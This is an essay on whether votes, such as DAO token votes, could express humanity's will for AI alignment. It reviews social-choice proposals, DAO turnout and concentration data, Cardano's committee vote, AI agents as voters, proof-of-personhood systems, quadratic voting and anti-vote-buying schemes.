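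Once people know that an AI will follow society's values, they have a reason to change society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how they might do it. According to a summary by GCRI, the institute where Baum works, the possibilities include changing who is in the population, through fertility policy or even genocide. Baum proposes ethical analysis to tell good influence from bad, and governance to act on the difference. Both would be difficult. If a campaign persuaded members of group A to vote for their own convenience, nobody could tell from the ballots alone whether it was manipulation or ordinary politics.

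### Agreeing on principles instead

Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about other moral questions, rather than trying to identify humanity's preferences. He thinks evidence and argument are unlikely to bring all reasonable people to one moral theory, so building any single theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, even if it were true. Adding up preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because the total would include malicious and ill-informed preferences and ignore how benefits are distributed. He explores three ways to find principles that people could accept as fair.

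People might already agree on some principles for different reasons. For example, many religious and secular traditions support human rights. But the most widely supported rights mostly specify what an AI should not do, and agreement on broader principles can be shallow. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five values, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially on what those values mean and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and regions including Africa and Central Asia had little representation.

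His second suggestion uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel expects them to want safety and opportunities for human control, and perhaps special attention to the worst-off. In the refusal vote, people behind the veil would not know whether they were the person asking for the cruel message or the family receiving it. That seems to favour allowing refusals, but they might also be the patient whose urgent question an AI refuses by mistake. Even experts disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for giving everyone's welfare equal weight, while Rawls gave priority to the worst-off.

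The third, democratic route is for people to discuss and vote on principles for AI, so that the AI would not have to add up their preferences for every decision. This is probably the most natural use for a DAO. Gabriel admits that it brings back the difficulties of combining votes, and agreeing on principles does not remove them. People who agree to "respect human autonomy" can still split 60 to 40 over whether a refusal respects it.

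Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject humanity's aggregate preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that comparing how much different people would gain or lose needs a moral justification that preferences can't supply. A single AI that tried to satisfy everyone's preferences would also face the same impossible calculations as a central planner, and no developer able to build it would have the incentive to serve humanity impartially. The calculation argument is strong against an AI that plans everything, but it barely applies to a DAO that votes on one question at a time. The incentive argument applies to both.

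They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A general assistant might refuse to write the cruel message, while a tool for novelists might write it. People wouldn't have to agree on a single policy for all AI, which removes some of the conflict in the example. A standard should be one that nobody can reasonably reject, so some people may deserve a veto. If most users want a model to copy stories, for instance, the copyright holders could block it. Ballots would have to record the reasons for an objection, and somebody would have to judge whether it is reasonable.

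An obvious objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies:

- An AI could follow standards people *would* agree to, even if they haven't negotiated them.
- If a system barely affects outsiders, each group can use its own.
- People should find it easier to agree on some standards than on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences.

The last two are persuasive for a novelist's tool but help less with an AI that affects everyone, which is the case a vote of all humanity is meant for. For such an AI, people may have to fall back on hypothetical agreement, which, unlike an actual vote, doesn't let anyone refuse. Whoever works out what everyone would agree to also has much the same power as whoever runs an extrapolation.

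### Can technology elicit humanity's will?

Konya and colleagues are much more optimistic about finding a will to follow. They argue that humanity should choose its own future, and that powerful systems pursuing anything else would risk taking that choice away. Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the preference that remains after deliberation and moves the person to act. The will of humanity is then the set of everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures, even when those preferences conflict.

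One approach represents the will of humanity as a "Will matrix", in which each row is a person and each column is an item, such as a wish, a value or a proposal. Each entry measures how well the item fits what that person wants. The estimate of how much someone would welcome a possible future is the sum of their entries, each multiplied by how far that future would realize the item.

Suppose someone scores "AI helps with every lawful request" at 0.9 and "AI does nobody serious harm" at 0.8. A future with refusals might realize the first to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 1, for a weighted total of 0.36 + 0.80 = 1.16. A future without refusals might realize them to degrees 1 and 0.3, for 0.90 + 0.24 = 1.14. The person's will seems to favour refusals. But if the forecaster changes 0.3 to 0.4, the second total rises to 1.22 and the result reverses, even though the person's scores haven't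 changed. A vote can supply those scores, but the forecast has to come from another source.

The matrix is also far too large to fill in. Konya and colleagues imagine that every human contributes one item and then spends a year doing nothing but rating items, at ten seconds each. They would fill in about 0.04% of the matrix, and the rest would take more than 30 lifetimes. Software therefore has to choose which items people see and predict the missing ratings. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, reportedly predicts ratings with 75% to 80% accuracy. But if most of the entries are predictions, nobody expressed most of this "will".

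Such tools also need a rule for choosing which statements represent a group. Some favour "bridging" statements, which appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first has 45% support and the second 32.5%. A bridging rule picks the second because its lowest support in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. That may be a good way to find common ground, but most people in both parties do not approve of the chosen statement.

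Newer tools use language models to write a statement on the group's behalf. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements* (2026) observes that some designers want more moderate opinions, some want statements that everyone can endorse and others want better individual reasoning. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models under-represent minority views in summaries and that the order of the contributions affects the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that the participants' endorsement is not enough of a safeguard and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a summary represents them.

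The most useful part of the proposal for a DAO may be its account of when a vote reveals somebody's will. Konya and colleagues require a deliberate, voluntary action whose effect on the future everyone understands. An ordinary opinion poll fails this test if nothing depends on the answers. The Inclusive.AI experiment arguably fails too, because its result bound no developer. A vote that automatically changes a fee on Uniswap comes closer to passing, at least for voters who understand the code. A vote on an AI's behaviour would pass only if the developer had committed to act on it.

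Konya and colleagues describe their definition as at best an approximation, and they take no position on how to combine the rows of the matrix into a decision. Even if the matrix contained every answer that the four groups gave about refusals, the proposal could pass or fail depending on how those answers were combined.

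## Whose votes count in DAOs today?

In the DAOs researchers have studied most closely, a small share of the tokens is used in a typical vote, and a few large holders or delegates control most of that share. The detailed evidence mostly covers 2020 to early 2023, when several teams collected complete voting histories. Newer figures are less complete but similar.

### Turnout by tokens, holders and delegated votes

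Turnout in a DAO can mean the share of all tokens that voted, the share of token holders who voted, or the share of delegated votes that delegates used. These measures differ widely at Uniswap. *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) examined its on-chain votes up to December 2022 and found that 773 addresses took part in an average vote, using 4.6% of the token supply. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) counted about 368,000 holders a month later, so those voters were roughly 0.2% of holders. Holders had delegated about 20% of the supply by March 2022, according to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022). If that share stayed the same, the average vote used a little under a quarter of the delegated votes.

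*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) has the largest of the older samples, 872 DAOs that vote on Snapshot. It measures how much of the vote comes from "contributors", meaning a DAO's owners, administrators and developers.

| Study | DAOs | Data up to | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritsch and colleagues | Compound, Uniswap | March 2022 | Share of all tokens that voted | Under 10% on average |
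| Falk and colleagues | Aave, Compound, Lido, Uniswap | December 2022 | Share of all tokens that voted | 3.2%, 7.7%, 5.6%, 4.6% |
| Fritsch and colleagues | Compound, Uniswap, ENS | March 2022 | Number of delegates who hold most of the delegated votes | 8, 11, 18 |
| Feichtinger and colleagues | 21 DAOs | January 2023 | Number of delegates who hold most of the delegated votes | Fewer than 10 in 17 of the DAOs |
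| Kitzler and colleagues | 872 DAOs | December 2022 | Contributors' average share of the votes cast | Over half in 66 DAOs; median 4.26% |

Aave and Compound are lending services, Lido stakes tokens on its users' behalf, and ENS registers readable names for blockchain addresses.

Measuring turnout as a share of the total supply slightly understates it, because about a third of Compound's and Uniswap's tokens were not yet in circulation in early 2022. As a share of the tokens in circulation, average turnout was up to 15%, still far below the roughly 70% that Fritsch and colleagues cite for shareholder votes at US companies. The company figure somewhat overstates investors' own participation, because professional fund managers cast many of those votes for savers who don't vote themselves.

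More recent research by Cong and co-authors, cited by Balietti and colleagues, found average participation of 6.3% across 342 DAOs. Participation can be higher in individual votes. The UNIfication vote of December 2025, which offered UNI holders an obvious financial benefit, drew votes equal to about an eighth of the original supply. A vote on the Solana blockchain reached 60.7% participation in August 2026, but Crypto Valley Journal (2026) explains that the operators who run the network vote by default with the stake other people have delegated to them.

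### How few voters make a majority

Falk and colleagues measure concentration with the "minimal quorum", the smallest number of voters whose combined weight reaches half of the votes cast on a proposal. It is unrelated to the quorum a proposal needs to be valid.

Suppose three voters have weights of 30, 15 and 10, and forty-five others have 1 each, for a total of 100. The two largest voters hold 45 between them, which is less than a majority. Adding the third brings the sum to 55, so the minimal quorum is three. If those three agree, they outvote the other forty-five.

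On the four platforms in the study, the top three or four voters could usually decide the result. At Lido, votes drew an average of only 6.5 voters.

Delegated votes are just as concentrated. In 12 of the 21 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, three or fewer delegates held a majority, and in two of them, Braintrust and Strike, a single delegate did. These counts may overstate how many independent people share control, because a large holder who wants to support several delegates has to split their tokens among several addresses.

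It is less clear whether concentration is getting worse. Feichtinger and colleagues saw a slight trend towards less concentrated control in some DAOs. But Falk and colleagues cite an earlier study of decentralized finance, which found that holders with more tokens than average bought still more over time.

The largest delegates in Compound and Uniswap have rarely used their majority against everybody else. Fritsch and colleagues compared the largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of voting rights, with all the others. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and on one Uniswap proposal, which received 50.5% support from the large delegates' votes and 34.5% from the small delegates' votes. The venture capital firm a16z lost a vote on whether to launch a version of Uniswap on another blockchain, BNB Chain, and some of the delegates to whom it had given votes opposed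 its position.

So large voters don't usually seem to overrule a majority of small ones. But the comparison covers only votes cast on proposals that reached a final on-chain vote. It leaves out any proposals that sponsors dropped after learning that a large holder disliked them, and any small holders who didn't vote because they expected to lose.

Kitzler and colleagues found that contributors cast more than half of the voting power on average in 66 of the 872 DAOs (the paper gives this as 7.54%). This count includes contributors to other DAOs, such as a developer at one project who votes in another, so it is not the share of DAOs in which insiders can decide alone. The votes of a DAO's own contributors decided at least one proposal in 178 DAOs, and 2,100 of the 35,124 proposals overall, or about 6%. Insiders played a minor part in the vote in most of these DAOs, though the researchers could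 count only those whose addresses they identified.

Voting power can also change hands just before a vote. Kitzler and colleagues checked 8,116 proposals against blockchain records and found shifts in token ownership large enough to change the majority in 1,202 of them, or 14.81%. These shifts became much more frequent as the vote approached, which suggests that some people buy tokens for a particular decision. A snapshot of holdings can't prevent this if they buy before it is taken.

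### Why most holders don't vote

Not voting can be sensible for a small holder. If a proposal would make a $10 difference to someone whose vote has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding it, voting is worth $10 × 1/10,000 = $0.001, or a tenth of a cent. The time it takes to read the proposal, even if only a minute, is worth more than that. For a holder with $1 million at stake and a 1-in-10 chance of being decisive, voting is worth $100,000, which is enough to pay somebody to read every proposal.

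This predicts that large holders will vote more often, and both studies of delegates found that those with more voting power took part more. One exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate in March 2022, which had 12.8 million UNI from a single address and had never voted.

Some people try to vote and fail. At ENS, almost 30% of the votes on an average day came from addresses with no voting power. Feichtinger and colleagues suspect that many of these voters didn't know they first had to delegate their tokens to themselves. Voting may also carry a legal risk. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission argued that everyone who had voted in Ooki DAO, a trading platform, was liable for its regulatory violations, although Falk and colleagues doubt that this discouraged voters elsewhere.

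The subject matter of the proposals probably doesn't help either. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs by topic. The largest group, 23%, dealt with liquidity and lending settings, such as how much users may borrow against an asset.

Voting is worth more to somebody who also counts the benefit to other people. If a proposal is worth $10 to each of 100,000 members, it is worth $1 million in total, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of casting the deciding vote is worth $100 to that voter. This may be part of why so many people vote in national elections, where a single ballot almost never changes the result. A vote on advanced AI might appeal to the same motive, so turnout in financial DAOs is a poor guide to how many people would take part. Turnout could still be low if people were asked to vote repeatedly on technical details.

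### The case for letting token holders decide

The best argument for token voting is that the people who decide also bear the financial consequences. Holders of MakerDAO's token, for example, voted on which assets could back its digital currency, DAI. If they accepted bad assets, their own tokens would lose value. Balietti and colleagues point out that this reduces a problem familiar from companies, where managers can take risks with the owners' money.

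Token voting also makes fake accounts useless, so a DAO that uses it doesn't need to know who its voters are. Someone with 100 tokens has 100 votes whether they keep them in one wallet or spread them over a hundred. If each account had one vote, that person could get 100 votes by opening 100 accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

Buying enough tokens to take over a large DAO is expensive. Falk and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have needed hundreds of millions of dollars to change the outcome of most of the votes they studied. The estimate assumes that other voters wouldn't react, and it counts the full price of the tokens. The attacker could sell some of them afterwards, so the eventual loss might be much smaller.

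Smaller DAOs can be cheap to take over. Build Finance was a DAO set up to fund new ventures around its own token, BUILD. In February 2022, after one failed attempt, someone gathered enough tokens to pass a proposal that gave them the power to issue new ones. They then created more than a billion new tokens and sold off the DAO's holdings, gaining about $470,000. The other members lost all control of the organization, and attempts to persuade the attacker to return the money failed.

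The attacker had put money at risk too. The takeover was attractive because control was worth more than it cost to acquire, and low turnout lowers that cost. A DAO's size does not fully protect it. In 2024, a trader known as Humpy built up a large position in Compound's token and passed a proposal to send part of Compound's reserves to a vault the trader controlled.

Owning tokens doesn't always give voters a reason to help the DAO. Balietti and colleagues describe how a trader could bet on the token's price falling and then vote for something harmful. They also cite Cong and co-authors' finding that the managers of proposals made market-adjusted returns of 9.5% from insider trading. Voters may also protect a source of income at the expense of other users. Crypto Valley Journal gives the example of Solana Company, which opposed a plan to reduce staking rewards sooner. The company may have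 been right about the plan, but it wasn't neutral, because it earned about 99.4% of its revenue from staking in the second quarter of 2026.

When the incentives do work, they help owners control what they own. Investors who helped pay for Uniswap have some claim to a larger say over its treasury, much as shareholders do. They received 17.8% of the original UNI supply, and Lido's investors received 22.18% of its tokens. One critic quoted by Falk and colleagues thinks such systems work as intended and objects only when their promoters call them decentralized.

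That defence is much weaker when decisions affect people who own nothing in the DAO. Someone who loses a job to an AI system, or gets dangerous medical advice from one, may have far more at stake than an investor but hold no tokens. Weighting votes by money measures what people could afford to buy, and $10 may matter more to one person than $10,000 does to another. A token vote on how AI should treat everybody would therefore show only what the token's owners wanted, even if all of them voted.

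### Delegation

Delegation seems like a natural answer to apathy, because a holder can choose somebody who has time to read the proposals instead of following every vote. ENS shows that this can work. It required people to name a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and on average about 60% of holders either voted or had a delegate who did.

In some DAOs, most delegated votes don't come from small holders choosing a representative. Fritsch and colleagues call a delegate a community delegate if no single holder supplies half or more of their votes. In early 2023, community delegates had about half of the votes at ENS, Gitcoin and Hop, but about 10% or less at Compound, Fei and Uniswap. Many of the other delegates may be large holders who have delegated to another address of their own.

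### Cardano's near-deadlock

Holders of ada, the currency of the Cardano blockchain, govern it through on-chain votes. They assign their votes to representatives, and the system needs those representatives to turn up. The operators of stake pools, which produce the blockchain's blocks, vote separately with the stake in their pools. A seven-member Constitutional Committee then checks many of the decisions against Cardano's constitution.

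In August 2026, the terms of four of the committee's seven members were about to end, and the committee needed at least five members. Candidates had already won an off-chain election, but representatives and pool operators had to confirm them on-chain by 1 September. According to Crypto Valley Journal, failure to confirm them would have left the committee with three members and blocked treasury payments, changes to network settings, constitutional amendments and major upgrades. Ordinary transactions would have continued.

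Confirmation required 67% of the representatives' voting power and 51% of the pools' stake. Support rose very late:

| | Representatives | Pools |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| Four days later | 37.9% | 7.9% |
| Late August | 51.7% | 10.8% |
| Shortly before the deadline | 66.3% | 39% |
| At the deadline | 72.0% | 56.2% |

COINTURK's *Cardano'da yönetişim oylaması kritik eşikte kaldı* (2026) provides the figures from shortly before the deadline and reports that Intersect, Cardano's membership organization, publicly appealed for votes. The final figures come from DRepTalk's *₳120M leaves the treasury as two governance votes reach their deadline*.

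When voting closed, 166 representatives had voted for the candidates and only 8 against. The candidates could still have lost if too few representatives and pools had voted, because the rules count not voting as a no. Pool operators cast more than half of their ballots for that fortnight in its last five days. The vote passed, and DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own* confirms that the new terms began on time.

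The 72% also excludes ada assigned to a standing option called "always abstain", which the count ignores. Holders had assigned 9.78 billion ada to that option and 5.13 billion to representatives. The votes in favour carried roughly 3.7 billion ada, about a quarter of the combined total. If abstentions had counted against the candidates, as not voting did, the vote would have failed by a wide margin.

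Participation has since fallen further. By mid-September 2026, only 271 representatives had voted in the previous 60 days, compared with 342 in mid-July. A few of the largest representatives can still change the outcome of a vote. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* describes a research package worth 32.9 million ada that passed in June after three large representatives switched from abstaining to voting yes. Two of them, Yoroi and EMURGO, later cast identical votes on all nineteen treasury requests decided in July. Because votes are weighted, the Cardano Summit lost its funding even though more than twice as many representatives supported it as opposed it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Cardano Summit vote fails*.

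Whose votes count can depend on which changes a sponsor puts in the same proposal. One measure in August would have lowered the minimum fee for stake pools and raised some memory limits. Pools could vote on it because it changed the memory limits, and it failed with 34.5% of their stake in favour. Within days, a sponsor submitted the fee cut alone. Pools have no vote on the fee, although it is part of their income.

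Intersect gets higher turnout when it polls its own members. In its board election that September, 139 people voted, 25% of those eligible according to Intersect's *Board Election Results* (2026). But they had all paid to join, so they probably cared more than the average token holder.

### Projects that cut back on voting

Some projects have responded to these problems by holding fewer votes. In June 2025, the team behind Jupiter, a trading platform on Solana, suspended DAO votes for the rest of the year. The same month, holders of ApeCoin, a token linked to the Bored Ape Yacht Club collection of digital art, voted to close their DAO and hand its work to a new organization. Yuga Labs, the company behind the collection, had proposed the change.

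A smaller group can decide faster and is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, which may make it a sensible choice for a software business. But if a team can suspend the voting, holders can vote only as long as the team allows it. ApeCoin holders did get to vote on closing their DAO, but votes were weighted by tokens, so large holders could end voting rights that small holders wanted to keep.

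### AI agents as voters

AI agents could remove much of the work of voting. Balietti and colleagues suggest that an agent could watch for proposals that matter to a holder and either alert them or vote according to preferences they set beforehand. If reading a proposal takes the holder no effort, even a vote worth a tenth of a cent is worth casting.

Capponi and colleagues built a similar agent and tested it in simulation on the 3,383 past proposals. For each proposal, the agent collected the text, the forum discussion, the voting so far, similar earlier proposals and market data. A language model then chose an option and explained why. Its choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. The researchers conclude that the agent could be a viable substitute for an average voter.

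Most of these results were easy to predict, however. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. The agent matched the result on 99% of two-option proposals that called for a change, but on only 64% of other two-option proposals. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had no more than 60% of the voting power, it matched 54.2%. The agent did almost as well overall when it couldn't see the discussion or the voting so far, matching 91.7% of results, so it wasn't just copying the leader. But DAO votes are public, and the language model's training data may include some of the results.

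A more basic problem is that matching the result of a vote doesn't show that an agent represents any particular holder. Suppose nine holders always vote yes and a tenth always votes no. An agent that always votes yes matches every result but misrepresents the tenth holder every time. Capponi and colleagues didn't ask their agent to represent any one holder. They instructed it to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth, a goal some members might reject. There is also little sign that it was especially good at this, since token prices rose after about half of the decisions it favoured, about as often as they did after the decisions the DAOs actually made.

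A better experiment would ask token holders to write down their preferences, let agents vote on their behalf on contested proposals, and then have the holders read the proposals and say how they would have voted. It should also check whether agents built on the same model make the same mistakes, which would make them vote like a bloc.

Even agents that passed such a test would not change the voting weights. If none of the forty-five small voters in the earlier example had voted, and faithful agents now voted for all of them, the three largest holders would still win 55 to 45.

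## Would one person, one vote make the result representative?

Giving each person one vote would reverse that result, because the forty-five small holders would outvote the three large ones. But it would make the vote vulnerable to Sybil attacks, because a smart contract can count only accounts, not people. The three large holders could open another 43 accounts between them and win by 46 to 45.

A DAO with equal votes therefore needs proof of personhood. Checking that each human has only one account is hard, and even a small share of fakes can change a close result. If a million people vote and split 51% to 49%, just over 20,000 fake accounts voting for the losing side would reverse the outcome.

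### Iris scans

The best-known biometric system is World ID, from the project once called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. If humanity used World ID to vote on AI, the electoral roll would depend on a company co-founded by the head of a leading AI developer.

To get the strongest form of World ID, a person visits an Orb, a metal ball with cameras that photograph the eyes. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. If none match, the person gets a credential on their phone. They can then show a voting contract that they hold a valid credential and haven't already used it in that vote, without identifying themselves. This relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it.

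World ID also has two weaker levels of verification, a selfie and a government document, and each organization using it chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A selfie does little to stop somebody who wants several votes. The World ID app is now available in more than 150 countries, but "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

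Enrolment figures can mislead for the same reason. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025, of which only 12.35 million belonged to verified people. By July 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reported more than 39 million users and more than 18 million people verified with an Orb. These are the company's own figures. The world has roughly 5.8 billion adults, so about one in 320 could vote. At the pace of those fifteen months, verifying the rest would take over a thousand years.

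Enrollment is also uneven across countries. Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reports nearly two million registered users, apparently in Colombia alone. That would be about one Colombian adult in twenty, compared with about one in 150 worldwide, though some of these users may never have visited an Orb.

Colombia's regulator has since closed the project there. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* dates the original order to October 2025 and the rejection of the companies' appeal to June 2026. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that the regulator concluded users had not given fully free and informed consent, partly because the company paid them in cryptocurrency, which could influence their decision to hand over biometric data.

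Spain has stopped the scans twice. The data protection agency halted the project in 2024, after about 400,000 people there had scanned their irises for around €80 each, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) records that the company wrote to the agency about its updated operations on 23 January 2026. The company reopened in Barcelona in February but suspended the scans within days, after the agency warned that they might break the law. PPC Land notes that the warning was preventive, not a finding of a violation.

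Elsewhere, Fortune (2025) reported a ban in Hong Kong, and Biometric Update's *World ID Orb* page lists a suspension in the Dominican Republic. Biometric Update reported in January 2025 that Brazil had banned the company from paying people for their biometric data. But regulators haven't shut World out of Europe, where El País lists recent launches in Germany, Austria, Italy, Poland, Portugal and the United Kingdom.

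Some regulators have also ordered World to delete data. This is a problem for an electoral roll because the system has to keep something from a person's first scan to recognize them if they come back for a second account. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* describes how World now divides each encrypted iris code into pieces that outside institutions hold. World appealed against the German decision and asked for clarity on whether this makes the data anonymous. Colombia's regulator rejected a similar argument about anonymity because the system could still identify people.

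Enrolling so many people would cause errors even where the scans are legal. Each of 5.8 billion people would have to be compared with everyone enrolled before them, which takes about 17 quintillion comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a trillion comparisons, a hypothetical rate, it would still turn away about 17 million people as duplicates.

### Documents and vouching

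Government documents reach far more people. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* estimates that over 800 million people have no official proof of identity, more than half of them children. That leaves fewer than 400 million adults, or under 7% of the world's adults. But about one adult in five in Sub-Saharan Africa has no ID, and in Niger the gap in ID ownership between men and women reaches 20 percentage points.

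An identity document also doesn't necessarily let its holder vote online. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to digital ID for online transactions. In the surveyed countries that have such systems, about 32% of adults reported owning a digital ID and 23% reported using one. Ownership ranged from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey.

A DAO that accepted these documents would have to trust every government that issues them. To gain votes, a government could issue papers to people who don't exist. It could also refuse papers to opponents it feared. Even genuine passports may not be limited to one per person, since someone with two citizenships may hold two.

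The remaining method relies on existing members to vouch for new ones. At Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a deposit and needs one member to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge a suspicious application, and jurors from an outside protocol then decide. This requires neither an Orb nor a government, but membership tends to spread through the founders' social circles because newcomers have to find a willing member. Sharma and colleagues counted about 35,200 holders at Proof of Humanity in late 2022, of whom about 3,100 had voted.

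An online vote using any of the three methods leaves out people who don't use the internet, unless they have another way to take part. More than two billion people are offline, mostly in poorer countries.

### Quadratic voting and fake accounts

One person, one vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Quadratic voting, which the AGI Alignment DAO and Inclusive.AI used, is meant to correct this by requiring n² credits for n votes, so the first vote takes 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more.

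The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl gave the best-known argument for this price. Suppose a voter would gain *u* if a proposal passed, and each vote they buy raises its chance of passing by *p*. Buying *n* votes is worth *pun* to them and costs *n*². They do best by buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth, which happens at

n = pu / 2

If *p* is the same for everyone, somebody with three times as much to gain buys three times as many votes, so the totals for and against are proportional to people's total gains and losses. In the earlier example, 40 supporters would each gain three units and 60 opponents would each lose one. The supporters lose an ordinary vote but win a quadratic one by two to one.

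A flat price wouldn't have this effect. Anyone who valued a vote at more than the price would keep buying until their money ran out, and everyone else would buy none.

Lalley and Weyl proved that, under their assumptions, the welfare lost through wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. In their model, people pay with real money, which the system shares out among the voters. The model measures a gain by what somebody would pay for it, so a rich person's mild preference can count for more than a poor person's urgent need. Giving everybody the same number of artificial credits removes the rich person's advantage but weakens the proof. Credits have no value outside the voting, so a person who cares about only one question will spend them all on it, however much or little they care.

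The model also assumes that voters know what they stand to gain, agree on how much one vote matters, and act separately. In a worldwide vote, *p* would be so small that hardly anyone would pay for even a fraction of a vote out of self-interest. People might still vote out of duty or anger, but the proof doesn't show that the strength of those motives would be proportional to what they stand to gain.

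Fake accounts undermine the pricing. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If its owner splits the credits evenly over four accounts, each can spend 25 credits on 5 votes, for a total of 20. Splitting a budget evenly over *k* accounts multiplies its votes by √*k*, so a hundred accounts with one credit each could buy 100 votes. The damage is greater if the DAO gives every new account its own 100 credits, since four accounts can then buy 40 votes.

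Proof of personhood stops people from creating fake accounts, but it doesn't stop them from controlling other people's real ones. Under quadratic voting, if three friends with 100 credits each let a fourth person with 100 credits direct their spending, that person controls 40 votes, and all four account holders would pass an iris scan.

### Buying a real person's vote

A scan at enrolment doesn't show who controls the credential on voting day. Its owner might have sold it, rented it out for one vote or handed it over under threat. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that governments or anyone else controlling the Orbs could track and coerce people, and that attackers could secretly acquire World IDs.

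Equal voting can also make control cheaper to buy. In a vote of a million people that splits 51% to 49%, a buyer needs to switch just over 10,000 voters. At €80 each, roughly what Spaniards received for a scan, that would cost about €800,000. Many people would presumably accept less, since a single vote so rarely changes the result. By contrast, Falk and colleagues estimated that changing most votes at large token-based DAOs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

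In a national election with a secret ballot, someone who sells their vote can take the money and still vote however they like, because the buyer can't check. On a blockchain where ballots are public, the buyer can see how each account voted, and can even write a smart contract that automatically pays every account that voted yes.

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI, aims to bring back the seller's ability to cheat the buyer. It grew out of a 2019 proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and works roughly as follows:

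1. Each voter registers a cryptographic key, which they use to sign their ballots.
2. They encrypt each ballot so that only a coordinator can read it, and post it on the blockchain.
3. They can replace their key at any time by sending another encrypted message. A ballot signed with the old key no longer counts, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a valid one.
4. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, counts the valid ballots and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the total is correct.

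A voter can therefore secretly change the key and then show the buyer a signed ballot for the buyer's option. That ballot doesn't count, but the buyer has no way to know this.

Voters don't need to trust the coordinator to add up the votes correctly, because a false total would fail the proof. They do need to trust the coordinator to keep their ballots secret and to finish the count. A dishonest coordinator could tell a vote buyer which sellers had voted as promised. Dividing the decryption key among several organizations would reduce this risk, because a minimum number of them would have to collude to read the ballots.

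MACI can't protect somebody whose employer or relative watches them until voting closes. It also can't protect voters who hand a buyer their credential before registering a key, because the buyer can register one instead. A buyer can also promise to pay everyone if a proposal passes, which gives people a reason to support it without proof of how they voted.

### DAOs that count people

Sharma and colleagues compared ten DAOs and concluded that voting power became less concentrated over time under one person, one vote and more concentrated under token voting. In five of the token-based DAOs, it became more concentrated on at least one measure. The result for one person, one vote is based on two DAOs, Proof of Humanity and Meta Gamma Delta, and Meta Gamma Delta had only 19 voters.

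The table compares them with Compound, which uses token voting. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has equal weight, to 1, where one voter has all the weight. Entropy is higher when more voters share the weight more evenly. The last row gives the highest entropy each DAO could have with its number of voters.

| | Compound | Proof of Humanity | Meta Gamma Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2,483 | 3,086 | 19 |
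| Fewest voters who could control a result | 15 | 1,448 | 9 |
| Gini of voting weight | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gini after counting how often people vote | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of voting weight | 5.86 | 11.46 | 4.22 |
| Highest possible entropy | 11.28 | 11.59 | 4.25 |

The large difference between 15 people and 1,448 is what equal voting should produce. The trend over time is much weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues base it on rising entropy, but when weights are nearly equal, entropy depends almost entirely on the number of voters. Doubling the number of equal voters raises it by exactly 1, so Proof of Humanity's rising entropy may only mean that more people joined. Its Gini coefficient also rose slightly over time, which suggests more inequality.

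The fourth row of numbers shows another way power can concentrate. Members of Proof of Humanity had almost equal weight in any one vote, but some voted on far more proposals than others, so influence across all proposals was quite unequal. Sharma and colleagues caution that their results don't necessarily make one person, one vote the better system, given how few people voted at Meta Gamma Delta.

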